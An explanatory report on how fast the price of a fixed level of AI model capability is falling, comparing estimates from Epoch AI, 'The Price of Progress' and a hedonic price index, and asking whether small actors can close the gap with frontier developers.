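# The Falling Cost of a Given Level of AI Capability and Whether Small Actors Can Catch Up

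## What would it mean for small actors to catch up?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes text back; ChatGPT and Claude are the familiar examples. For several years the price of any fixed standard of work from such models has fallen fast. A number of companies have also published models that anyone can download, and these do about as well as the best commercial models did a few months earlier. Meanwhile the best models have gone on improving and their developers have gone on spending more. So it is hard to say whether small actors are catching up, and part of the trouble is that "catching up" can mean several things. (A small actor is a person, small firm, university, charity or poorer state that cannot pay to train a leading model.)

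Making a model and using one are separate expenses. A model contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine what it writes. In training, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the program while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters, until the model predicts that text well. The developer pays for this before anyone uses the model. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' questions, and each answer uses a little computing time. Providers measure text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and quote prices in dollars per million tokens.

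Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A single benchmark is useful only for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a benchmark can't distinguish a really good model from an extremely good one when both score 100%, and that bad and terrible models are just as hard to tell apart at the bottom of the scale. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives more credit for doing well on harder tests. The scale is arbitrary (Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150) and has no top, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

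The difference between closed and open-weight models matters a great deal to anyone without much money. A closed model is available only through a service that its developer or a partner runs. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, also called weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, though some licences forbid commercial use or restrict use in other ways. The frontier is the best performance any model has reached by a given date. The public frontier counts only released models, and the two can differ because developers sometimes hold their best models back.

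### Four ways of having AI

Buying by the token is the easiest way to start. The customer pays for each use, with nothing up front, and can use a leading model as soon as its developer starts selling access. But the customer lacks control. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the developer can charge for every query and put safeguards around the model, and that users typically cannot change the model.

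An actor that runs downloaded weights pays for a machine, electricity and someone to maintain the system, instead of paying a fee for access. Nobody can then meter the use or withdraw the model. The size of the machine needed varies enormously between models. Epoch AI describes Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as having about a trillion parameters, so at one byte each the weights alone would fill about a terabyte of memory. Many people who use open-weight models never download them. They buy access by the token from companies that host the models, such as Fireworks and Together, and can choose between sellers.

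A small actor can also fine-tune a model that somebody else trained, which means continuing the training briefly on its own examples. Nous Research did this with Meta's Llama 3, and some providers of closed models sell a limited form of fine-tuning as a service. Fine-tuning mainly requires good examples and skilled people, plus some computing, though far less than the original training.

Training a model from scratch incurs nearly all of its cost up front, for computing, data and scarce researchers, with no guarantee of a good model. Pilz and colleagues put the computing cost of OpenAI's GPT-3 at about $4.6 million in 2020 and cite a report of up to $100 million for GPT-4 three years later. A small actor can train a small or specialised model, but not a frontier model as OpenAI did.

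The published figures on falling prices and shrinking delays cover only some of these. Price figures are mostly for buying by the token. In data collected by Epoch AI, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens at its release in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored higher than GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions and cost 12 cents per million tokens. This drop greatly benefits customers, but we can infer little from it about the cost of training a model, adapting one, or owning the hardware.

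The lag is the number of months between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model, whose weights can be downloaded, reaching the same level. Epoch AI found that it averaged four months in the first five months of 2026. This figure doesn't measure how far behind small actors are, for two reasons. First, it is based on the best open-weight model of any size, so it applies only to those who own or rent the hardware to run that model. Models small enough for a consumer graphics card lag by up to a year, according to Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*. Second, the companies that trained these models are large. Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai account for most of the recent open-weight entries on Epoch's list. The four-month lag is therefore between two groups of large developers, and small actors benefit from it because the group that is behind chose to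 publish its models.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Why should a fall in cost fail to close the distance by itself? Pilz and colleagues answer with a simple model of training. A developer invests $i$ dollars. The state of the hardware turns the dollars into a number of computing operations, $f_h(i)$, and the state of the algorithms turns the operations into performance, $p$:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

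Performance here means something directly measurable, such as an image classifier's accuracy. Over time, chips do more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result, so a fixed sum buys more performance each year.

Their numbers allow a rough check on whether the two parts combine like this. Graphics processors used for machine learning doubled in operations per dollar about every two years. The computing needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, halved about every nine months. Over four years, hardware would therefore cut the cost by a factor of 4 and algorithms by a factor of about 40, or about 160 together. The observed cost of training a classifier to that accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of at least 200. The two results agree fairly well, given that the hardware and algorithm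 rates were estimated over different periods.

Improving efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more performance for every actor, including the richest. On a graph of performance against investment, both effects are the same shift of one curve, measured to the left for the access effect and upward for the performance effect.

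Before this idea was applied to computing budgets, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) worked it out for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, asking what happens to firms with little data if algorithms come to need less of it. Their proof carries over to money almost word for word. Suppose that after some advance, $i$ dollars buy the performance that a larger sum $g(i)$ bought before. As long as more money always buys more performance, anyone who spends the same amount as before now gets more, which is the performance effect. If $g$ also has no sudden jumps, the performance effect also brings an access effect, meaning that some sum smaller than $i$ now buys the performance that $i$ used to buy.

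Suppose an advance cuts the cost of training a given model to a tenth of what it was. A university with $1 million can now train a model that used to cost $10 million, which may well be last year's best model. A company with $100 million can now train one that used to cost $1 billion. The university can train a better model than before, but its budget is still a hundredth of the company's.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three actors and a "Capability X", a useful ability that a model gains when its performance passes a certain threshold. The actors are a large investor that wants to push the frontier forward, a secondary actor with a moderate budget (such as a company that builds AI tools into its products), and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to train one, then the secondary actor,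 and finally the individual. But the same improvements also help the large investor, which has a much better model by the time the individual trains one with Capability X. If there is a Capability Y that requires even higher performance, the large investor reaches that first too. A performance ceiling, beyond which extra performance is impossible or useless, would change this outcome.

The example assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone shares equally in the advances, and that an actor can use only the models it has trained itself. Pilz and colleagues state these assumptions and later drop them, and all three are false. Spending at the top has grown. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Advances also spread unevenly.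 OpenAI published the architecture and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 four years later. Both differences make catching up harder for small actors than it is in the example.

The assumption that actors can use only what they train is wrong in the other direction, and for small actors it is probably the biggest error of the three. The individual in the example waits through three rounds of progress to *train* a model with Capability X. A real individual can buy access when the large investor sells it, or download a comparable model when another developer publishes one. The example's waiting times therefore don't apply, but the logic of the two effects still holds, because cheaper inference also helps everyone at once, including rich users.

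### Three meanings of catching up

In the most modest sense, small actors catch up when they reach a level of performance that the leaders had at some earlier date. Price figures and lag figures both measure this. In a stricter sense, they catch up when they narrow the distance to today's frontier. The natural measure of that distance is the gap, which is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same day.

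These two come apart easily. On 20 April 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6. On the table of Epoch AI it scores 151.6, slightly above GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scores 158.2. So in a single week people with the right hardware had caught up with a model that led the field eight months before, and were more than six points short of the one that had just come out. (The margins of error on these scores are several points wide, so "slightly above" should not bear much weight.)

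Epoch AI estimated that from January 2023 to October 2025 open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points. Its estimate for early 2026 was four months and 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points on the gap, so the two periods are hard to tell apart. Epoch AI also estimated that the frontier advanced by 14 points a year over much of that time, so open-weight models must have improved at about the same pace to keep the gap from widening. Their users have repeatedly gained capabilities that were at the frontier a few months earlier, but there is no sign in these estimates that they are getting closer to the current frontier.

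The third meaning is gaining power relative to a rival, which no benchmark measures. The rival need not be an AI developer. If two small law firms on opposite sides of a case subscribe to the same model, both may write better briefs, but neither becomes more likely to win. Equal performance also doesn't guarantee equal power. Tucker and colleagues observe that a model which raises user engagement by 5% is worth more to a company with more users, because the improvement applies to more customers and products. A small actor could therefore match a large one's performance and still lose power relative to it. It could also gain an advantage over a competitor its own size by making better use of an old model, without coming near the frontier.

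People disagree about which of these matters. Some hold that matching an earlier frontier is enough for most purposes. A website that needs to filter abusive posts needs a model that filters well enough, and a better model somewhere else doesn't make that one less useful. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 study of what it costs to run models at a given level of performance, comes close to this view when its introduction lists wider access to leading capabilities among the reasons for following prices. Others hold that only relative power counts, because people in business, politics or war want AI to help them do better than somebody else, and a tool that everyone has confers no advantage. Tucker and colleagues describe the extreme case, a market where the top firm takes everything, so an advance that all firms share doesn't change who wins. They don't claim that all markets are like this, and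 Pilz and colleagues apply the point only to contests such as trading and litigation. The disagreement is mostly about how much of what people do with AI is competitive in this way.

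## How fast is the price of a given level of AI performance falling?

Price at fixed performance is the lowest price for which a buyer can get a given benchmark score on a given date. Estimates of how fast it falls range from under 2x to 900x a year. (A fall of 10x a year means something costing $10 today will cost $1 in a year.) The estimates differ mainly because researchers hold different things fixed, start at different dates, and measure the price of either tokens or finished pieces of work. Some real disagreement remains after accounting for these differences.

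### Following the cheapest model

The most direct method is to pick a score, note the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and measure how quickly that price drops. Ben Cottier and three colleagues at Epoch AI did this in March 2025 for six benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, mathematics, coding and chat. They chose scores that were records when a model first achieved them, then tracked each later model that reached the same score at a new lowest price. Providers charge different rates for the text a customer sends and the text the model writes, so the researchers averaged the two, giving the customer's text three times the weight. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price against date. The slope of that line gives a constant rate of decline, such as 40x a year.

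Take GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, the set of PhD-level science questions. GPT-4 answered 33% of them correctly. It and five later models each set a new lowest price for that score or better:

| Model | Release | Score | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
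| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

From GPT-4 to Phi 4 the price fell by a factor of about 310 in 21 months, or 1.75 years. Spread evenly, that comes to 27x a year:

$$\left(\frac{37.50}{0.12}\right)^{1/1.75} \approx 27$$

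Epoch AI's line gives about 40x because it starts at $53 instead of $37.50 and ends at 8 cents instead of 12. An even decline from GPT-4's price to Phi 4's would have reached about $4.50 by November 2023, when the real price was $15, and 84 cents by May 2024, when the real price was 13 cents. Because the earlier of the four prices in between are above that even path and the later ones are below it, the line that best fits all six prices is steeper.

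Both figures are valid. The 27x figure is the average decline from GPT-4's launch price to Phi 4's price in December 2024, while the 40x figure uses all six prices and so depends less on two particular models. The lowest price fell unevenly, though. It dropped from $6 to 13 cents, a factor of 46, between 26 February and 10 May 2024, and then by one cent over the next seven months.

The data are also a bit less precise than a single rate suggests. Phi 4 scored 53%, so it was a much better model than GPT-4, but the method doesn't account for the difference. Claude 3 Haiku qualified with exactly 33%, and Epoch AI estimates a standard error of around 3 percentage points for its own scores on that test. Epoch AI had no direct score for the original GPT-4, so it used the score of the June 2023 version, which had performed similarly on other tests.

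Across all the benchmarks and score levels, prices fell at rates of 9x to 900x a year, with a median of 50x. The observed price drops at the two extremes differed less than these annual rates suggest. The slowest decline was on HumanEval, a coding test, where the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo (as of June 2023) fell from $3.25 to 12 cents, a factor of 27 over eighteen months. The fastest was on the science questions, where the price of matching GPT-4o fell from $7.50 to 12 cents, a factor of about 62 over seven months. The 900x rate extrapolates the pace of those seven months, estimated from four models, to a whole year.

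Epoch AI found signs that prices were falling faster overall. When it included only prices from January 2024 onwards, the median rate of decline rose from 50x to 200x a year. It also warned that it was unclear whether the fastest declines would continue.

The method tracks the lowest price so far, so the series can fall or stay flat but never rise. That is the right measure for a buyer who can switch models the day a cheaper one appears. A small buyer, such as a clinic that has spent months checking one model's answers, may not be able to switch that quickly, and the price it pays may hardly change.

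### Paying for every token

Price per token became a poor measure of what an answer costs when developers started selling reasoning models, which generate many tokens of working before they answer. For example, if an ordinary model costs $2 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens on a question, the answer costs 0.2 cents. If a reasoning model costs $1 per million tokens but uses 10,000 tokens on the same question, the answer costs 1 cent.

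Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its price series for this reason. For six of its trends, it also checked whether the cost of running the whole test had fallen as fast as the price per token. Where the two differed most, the test cost had fallen 200x a year and the price per token 400x. This factor of two is small next to the spread between 9x and 900x, so the choice of unit mattered little among ordinary models. We can't conclude the same about reasoning models, because the check didn't include them.

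In *The Price of Progress*, first published in November 2025, Hans Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT calculated the price of running an entire benchmark, including all the reasoning. They collected the cheapest provider's price for each model from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025, then multiplied it by the number of tokens the model had used when Epoch AI tested it. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a set of competition mathematics problems (OTIS Mock AIME), and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real faults in software.

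Instead of following one score at a time, they fitted a single equation to all the models on a benchmark:

$$\log(\text{price}_{it}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}_i) + \beta_2 t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $i$ is the model, $t$ is the date in years, and $\varepsilon$ is what the equation leaves unexplained. The term with $\beta_1$ accounts for better models costing more. The logit, $\ln\left(\frac{y}{1-y}\right)$ for a score $y$, stretches the scale near its ends, so going from 90% to 95% counts for nearly four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. $\beta_2$ is the yearly change in the logarithm of price for a given score. For the science questions $\beta_2$ is about −1.67, and $e^{1.67}$ is 5.3, so the price falls by a factor of about 5.3 each year.

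That figure covers only models on the cost-performance frontier, meaning those that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model. The frontier rate for mathematics is 11.7x a year. Gundlach and colleagues round these two main results to 5–10x. The 90% confidence intervals are wide: 2.4x to 11.5x for science and 5.3x to 25.9x for mathematics. When they included every model, the rates fell to 3.8x for science and 7.0x for mathematics. Buyers who choose models without much regard to value should therefore expect a slower price decline than careful buyers.

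For coding, the estimate is a 4.7x fall a year, but it rests on only 13 data points. Its interval runs from 0.68x to 32x, so the data are compatible with the price of a given coding score rising by nearly half in a year or falling 32-fold. The summary "5 to 10x for knowledge, maths and software" could easily lead readers to think that all three estimates are equally well established, which is unfortunate because coding is one of the uses people pay most attention to.

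How fast the price falls also depends a lot on how good a model the buyer wants. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models into bands by science score and tracked the cheapest in each band, the price fell 31x a year in the top band and 1.7x in the lowest. Epoch AI also found that prices fell faster at higher performance levels. A customer using a weak, already cheap model to sort emails can therefore expect much smaller price drops than one who wants something close to last year's best.

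Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why these rates are so much lower than Epoch AI's median of 50x: they counted all tokens, including reasoning tokens; they had far more models for each benchmark; and they started in April 2024, after a period when prices may have been dropping unusually fast because the technology was new. The third reason is the least convincing because Epoch AI found that declines in general got faster after January 2024, although it does fit the GPT-4 example, where the price had already fallen from $37.50 to 50 cents by March 2024. Counting reasoning tokens, using a larger sample, and including months after Epoch AI's data ended in February 2025 probably explain the difference better.

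The rate of decline also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* cites work by Erol and colleagues (2025) in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5x a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2x on another. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms account for only about 3x a year of the decline. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes the much larger raw declines partly to hardware, pricing and to extra training that makes each later use cheaper.

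Gundlach and colleagues excluded cases where a model's price rose, which generally happened because the cheapest hosting companies had stopped offering it. This is reasonable, since a host closing a service is not evidence that technology has got worse, but customers who depended on those older models did pay more.

Reasoning models also give buyers a new way to save. Many let users choose how long the model reasons, and a cheap model that reasons at length may match an expensive one that answers at once. For Epoch AI's *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), Emberson and Roodman therefore looked for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token limits, as Zhu (2026) explains in *The Price of Intelligence*. Emberson and Roodman estimated that the cost of completing tasks at a given level has fallen about 13x a year since 2023. Epoch AI gave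 the same figure in September 2026 in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

Widening the choice to include adjustable reasoning settings can reduce the lowest price on any date but cannot raise it. These settings are fairly recent, so they probably reduce later prices more than early ones and make the decline steeper. Buyers benefit only if they try out the settings. A small charity that keeps the defaults may pay well above the lowest price.

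### An average for the whole market

All the rates so far describe how fast the lowest prices on the market are falling. Economists who measure inflation usually want an average over everything on sale, and they have two standard ways to calculate it.

A matched-model index tracks each product's price from month to month and averages the changes. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens all year, and in June a second model arrives that is twice as good and also stays at $10. From June onwards, $10 buys a model twice as good, but the index shows no change because neither price moved and a new product enters the comparison only in its second month.

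A hedonic index estimates how prices have changed for products of the same quality. To build one, a statistician estimates how much more buyers pay for better products, then adjusts prices for that difference. For laptops, the statistician might measure quality by processor speed and memory, but for AI they have to use benchmark scores.

Zhu built both kinds of index from 21,024 posted prices for text and code models, and estimated one capability number per model from scores on 64 benchmarks. The hedonic index comes from this equation:

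$$\log p_{et} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta_e + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{et}$$

The price of a listing $e$ in month $t$ depends on its capability $\theta_e$ and on a month effect $\delta_t$. The coefficient $\beta$ is the premium for an extra unit of capability, and the month-to-month changes in $\delta_t$ are the index. Zhu re-estimated the equation over rolling 13-month windows because the premium shrank as good models became common.

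From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell about 7% a year (0.07 in logarithms). The hedonic index fell 0.51 a year in logarithms, which multiplies the price by $e^{-0.51}$, or 0.60, each year. That is a fall of about 40%, or 1.7x, a year, with a wide 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

All of the quality-adjusted fall came from better models. The average posted price rose by 0.07 a year in logarithms, but the models on sale also improved, and at the going premium for capability that improvement was equivalent to a price fall of 0.58 a year. Subtracting 0.58 from 0.07 gives the −0.51. New models kept arriving at about the same prices as the models they surpassed. On this estimate, an agency that tracked only continuing products would miss 86% of the decline. Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software this way for its consumer price index.

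The decline was also uneven. Half of it happened in February and September 2025, and the models behind those drops included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the two smaller versions of GPT-5. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall. Its net change over those seven months was +0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. This could be the start of a plateau or a pause between drops, like the seven months in which the price of GPT-4's science score fell by a cent. Zhu warns against using the rate as a forecast, which seems right given how uneven the decline has been.

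(The first version of Zhu's paper gave a fall of 0.73 a year, and people may still quote it. It included August 2026, when the prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. The index dropped sharply that month, but among the 203 models with prices in both July and August the median change was zero. The version of November 2026 therefore stops at July.)

How can one market show falls of 1.7x a year and 13x a year? Averaging is a large part of the answer. An index gives weight to every model on sale, including those that nobody sensible would pick on price. The OECD's quality-adjusted index shows the same thing for an earlier period. According to Zhu, it fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, roughly 2.4x a year, over nearly the same months in which Epoch AI's typical threshold price was falling 50x a year. (The OECD's index also covers more than text, so the two aren't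 strictly comparable.)

Averaging can't fully explain the difference, because Zhu also tracked the lowest prices. The lowest price per token fell only 1.6x a year among models better than the January 2025 median, and 2.3x among models above that month's top-quarter threshold. This method is much closer to that of the threshold studies, but the rates are still far below theirs. The starting point probably explains some of the difference. Epoch AI starts measuring when a model first reaches a new level, usually at a high launch price, so it captures the whole drop as rivals arrive. At least seven models had already passed each of Zhu's thresholds in January 2025, so some of that drop had already happened. Zhu's data also includes the first half of 2026, when prices were flat.

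Zhu's main index gives an obscure listing the same weight as a heavily used one. For 56 models with usage records in 2025, a simpler version of the hedonic index fell about 7x a year, and about 21x when Zhu weighted each model by its share of tokens. If that held for the whole market, the prices most people paid fell much faster than 40% a year. But the data cover only one year and one marketplace, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

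It is still unclear how the price per task is changing. Zhu multiplied prices by the number of tokens each model used on a fixed set of tests. Two of the three resulting series rise and one falls, but the intervals for all three trends include zero. The main problem is that the token counts were measured only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. The series also include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so Zhu's result isn't evidence for or against their 13x figure.

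All these figures also use list prices, which exclude discounts for large customers and for work that can wait. Zhu can't tell whether these discounts have grown or shrunk. Large customers seem more likely to get them, so small actors would pay closer to the list price.

### When models have seen the test

Every estimate above depends on benchmark scores, and a model can score well on a benchmark because the questions were in its training data. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model does better on the benchmark than on new questions of the same difficulty.

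If a cheap model reaches GPT-4's score partly from memory, a threshold study overstates how far the price of GPT-4's ability on real work has fallen. Epoch AI acknowledged this risk and thought that developers' use of benchmark knowledge in training seemed to have become more common since 2024, which is also when the price declines it measured were fastest. The overlap doesn't prove that this training explains the faster declines, but it is a reason to treat the 200x figure more cautiously than the 50x figure.

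The effect on a hedonic index is less obvious. Zhu's capability scale uses ten benchmarks, called anchors, to link older models to newer ones. Developers reported 40% of the anchor scores. Seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly every model in the data, so Zhu could not simply compare models from before and after each anchor's publication. Zhu instead checked whether each anchor behaved differently for models from different years, after controlling for overall capability. Six of the nine anchors that allowed this check did. Contamination would produce that pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

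Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six. The ranking of the models hardly changed (the rank correlation with the old scale is 0.998, where 1 would be identical), but the estimated price decline shrank. A hedonic index uses the distances between models as well as their order, and those distances can change a lot even when the order stays the same.

In the version that treats each capability estimate as exact, a model one unit better costs about 2.7 times as much with all ten anchors and about 1.6 times as much without the six. The models on sale improved by about one and a half units either way. Without the six, that improvement therefore counts for roughly half as much in price terms, and the estimated decline drops from 0.89 a year to 0.38, or from 2.4x to 1.5x. Under a more cautious method, which Zhu chose before seeing the results, the decline drops from 0.51 to 0.34. That difference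 could be chance, but the interval for the lower figure includes zero.

The lower figures may not be the true ones, because the list of suspect benchmarks came from Zhu's own audit and removing them also leaves fewer links between old and new models. But the exercise does show that two capability scales can rank models almost identically and still imply rates of price decline that differ by a factor of two. The usual reassurance that all the benchmarks rank the models the same way is therefore very weak evidence that an estimated rate is right.

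### Which rate applies to which buyer

A firm's budget forecast depends heavily on which rate it uses. Suppose a firm spends $10,000 a year on AI, wants the same work done next year, and past rates continue. It would pay about $9,300 if it stayed with the same model, or $6,000 at the quality-adjusted average for the market. It would pay about $1,900 if it always moved to the best-value model for science-like questions, and about $770 at Emberson and Roodman's rate. It would pay only $200 at Epoch AI's median rate of 50x, but that rate is a poor basis for planning now because it comes from ordinary models and from data that end in early 2025.

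For a small organisation with modest, steady needs, even $1,900 is probably optimistic, because the price of the lowest performance band fell only 1.7x a year. The faster rates apply to a buyer whose task until recently required a leading model and who has time to test replacements. Testing them on the buyer's own past work, which no developer has published or trained on, also avoids much of the contamination problem.

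| Study | What it holds fixed | Period | Unit | Rate of fall per year | Buyer it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, threshold prices | A score on one benchmark, from the cheapest model that reaches it | November 2021 to February 2025 | Million tokens | 9x to 900x, median 50x | One who switches freely between ordinary models; mainly of historical use |
| *The Price of Progress*, frontier models | Score on one benchmark, by regression | April 2024 to November 2025 | Whole benchmark run | Science 5.3x, mathematics 11.7x, coding uncertain | One who pays for reasoning and shops for value |
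| *The Price of Progress*, by score band | A band of science scores | April 2024 to November 2025 | Whole benchmark run | 31x in the top band, 1.7x in the lowest | One who knows how good a model the job needs |
| Emberson and Roodman | A level of performance, by the cheapest route | Since 2023 | Completed task | About 13x | One who tunes settings as well as choosing models |
| Zhu, matched models | The model itself | January 2025 to July 2026 | Million tokens | About 7% | One who can't easily change model |
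| Zhu, hedonic index | Estimated capability, averaged over models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | Million tokens | About 40% (1.7x); 1.4x to 2.4x across methods | One who buys many different models, or a statistical agency |
| Zhu, per task | Estimated capability | April 2025 to July 2026 | Completed task | No decline established | None yet |

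## Why does the same performance get cheaper while the best stays expensive?

The cost of producing a token depends mainly on how many parameters the model uses to produce it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT explained why in an analysis of inference prices they wrote before *The Price of Progress*. Each parameter in use adds a little arithmetic, and the chip also has to fetch it from memory, so using half as many parameters roughly halves the work. A provider can therefore save money by getting equally good answers from fewer parameters, or by spending less on each parameter it uses. Prices can also fall if the provider accepts a smaller profit.

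### Where the savings come from

Developers can make a small model more capable by training it on more text. Suppose a developer halves the number of parameters and needs five times as much training text to match the original model's performance. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by text, so training costs about 2.5 times as much. But the developer pays for training only once, and every token the model then produces costs about half as much, so the smaller model is cheaper overall if it has many users. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also helps a small model match a larger one.

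A mixture-of-experts model contains many separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This saves computation because most of the model's parameters go unused each time. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token, though all 30 billion still have to fit in memory. Among the open-weight models in *The Price of Progress*, mixture-of-experts models gave the best value at medium and high scores, while "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, were still the cheapest way to get a low score. This is probably because experts stop being useful below a certain size and routing adds overhead. The mixture-of-experts models were also generally newer, so other improvements may account for some of their advantage. Still, if the technique does little for very small models, that would help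 explain why prices at the bottom of the market have fallen so slowly.

Better serving software lowers the cost of each parameter in use. A server can store its intermediate results for text it has already processed instead of recomputing them for every new token. It can have a small model draft the next few tokens and the large model check them all at once, which is faster than having the large model write them one at a time. It can also process many users' requests together, so that it reads the model's parameters from memory once for the whole group. Grouping requests this way needs a lot of traffic, so someone running a downloaded model for a single office can't do much of it and gets the full saving only by buying from a busy host.

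Newer chips do more computing per dollar, which lowers costs for everyone who buys or rents them. Competition lowers prices without lowering costs. Hosts of the same open-weight model compete with each other, so one that charges far more than its costs will lose customers. The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it, so it can more easily charge a high margin until a similar model comes along. Competition can cut prices only until margins are thin, but technical savings can continue to lower them after that.

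### How much is due to better algorithms?

*The Price of Progress* uses open-weight models to separate these causes. Their prices should contain little profit, so a fall in those prices should mostly reflect a fall in costs. Among the best-value open-weight models, the price of a given score fell 4.6x a year for science questions and 4.7x for mathematics. The next step is to remove the effect of cheaper chips. If the same computing costs 30% less each year, hardware alone cuts prices by a factor of $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$, and dividing by that leaves

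$$\frac{4.60}{1.43} \approx 3.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4.68}{1.43} \approx 3.3$$

That is where the figure of about 3x a year for algorithms comes from. "Algorithms" here means everything that is neither hardware nor profit, including better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. Comparing the open-weight rates with the rates for all models then gives a rough figure for shrinking margins:

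| Yearly fall in price, best-value models | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3x | 11.7x |
| Of which: shrinking margins | 1.15x | 2.5x |
| Of which: cheaper hardware | 1.43x | 1.43x |
| Of which: algorithms | 3.2x | 3.3x |

The three factors multiply to give the total. The margin factor is the weakest because it is based on the assumption that closed models got cheaper faster only because of competition. They may also have improved faster technically. In mathematics, the 90% interval for open-weight models, 1.9x to 11.3x, overlaps a good deal with the interval for all models, so the 2.5x could be largely noise.

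A smaller problem is that the calculation above assumes hardware costs fall 30% a year. Epoch AI's *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year* reports a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which cuts the cost of a given computation by a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would leave about 3.5x or 3.6x for algorithms, but the difference hardly matters when the interval for the science figure runs from 1.5x to 6.8x.

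More importantly, the 3x figure applies only to the best-value models. Across all the open-weight models in the data, the price of a given science score fell only about 1.2x a year, more slowly than hardware prices.

In their earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues accounted for hardware differently. They compared the mid-2025 prices of old and new open-weight models. Hosts were by then running all of these models on current chips, so there was no hardware trend to divide out. This gave estimates of 3x to 12x a year, depending on the statistical method, so 3x looks more like a lower bound than a central estimate, at least for the period before mid-2025. They also found that the price of input tokens, the text a customer sends, was falling almost twice as fast as the price of output tokens, the text a model generates. Users of reasoning models therefore benefit less, because these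 models generate a lot of text.

### Training to the same level with less computing

Training has been getting cheaper too, but the rate is harder to pin down because developers publish so little about what they spend. Ho and colleagues treat a model's capability $C$ as the result of the computing used to train it, $F$, and the quality of its algorithms, $b$:

$$C = k \log_{10} F + b$$

They estimate $k$, the benefit of extra computing, from Meta's Llama models, because models within one Llama family share most of their methods and differ mainly in size. They then use $k$ to calculate $b$ for other models and see how quickly it rises. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the same capability needs $10^{\Delta b/k}$ times less computing. Their central estimate is about 6x less each year, with a range from 1x (no progress) to 50x.

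The range is so wide because $k$ is in the exponent. Suppose $b$ rises by half a unit a year. If ten times as much computing adds half a unit of capability, the computing needed to reach a given capability falls 10x a year. If it adds a whole unit, the yearly reduction is only 3.2x, and if it adds a quarter of a unit, the reduction is 100x. Ho and colleagues estimated $k$ from just 12 Llama models.

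A more direct method, which doesn't need $k$, is to find the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and measure how fast that minimum falls. For models released between March 2023 and September 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and an average of ten benchmarks, the median fall is about 16x a year, and a weighted average across levels gives nearly 60x. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than its Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a fall of 40x a year. Ho and colleagues tried the same method and got estimates from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x, but put them in an appendix because they considered the method unreliable.

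The 6x and 60x estimates partly measure different things. Ho and colleagues wanted to know how much better algorithms had become, so they left out models they knew were distilled. The direct method measures the cost of catching up, or repeating a result that somebody else has already achieved, so it can include models trained with help from the leader's model. Catching up is cheaper than getting there first because the follower knows the result is possible, often knows roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on text written by the leader's model. It can also skip experiments that failed for the leader. None of these estimates count failed experiments, so the follower's full saving may be larger than they suggest.

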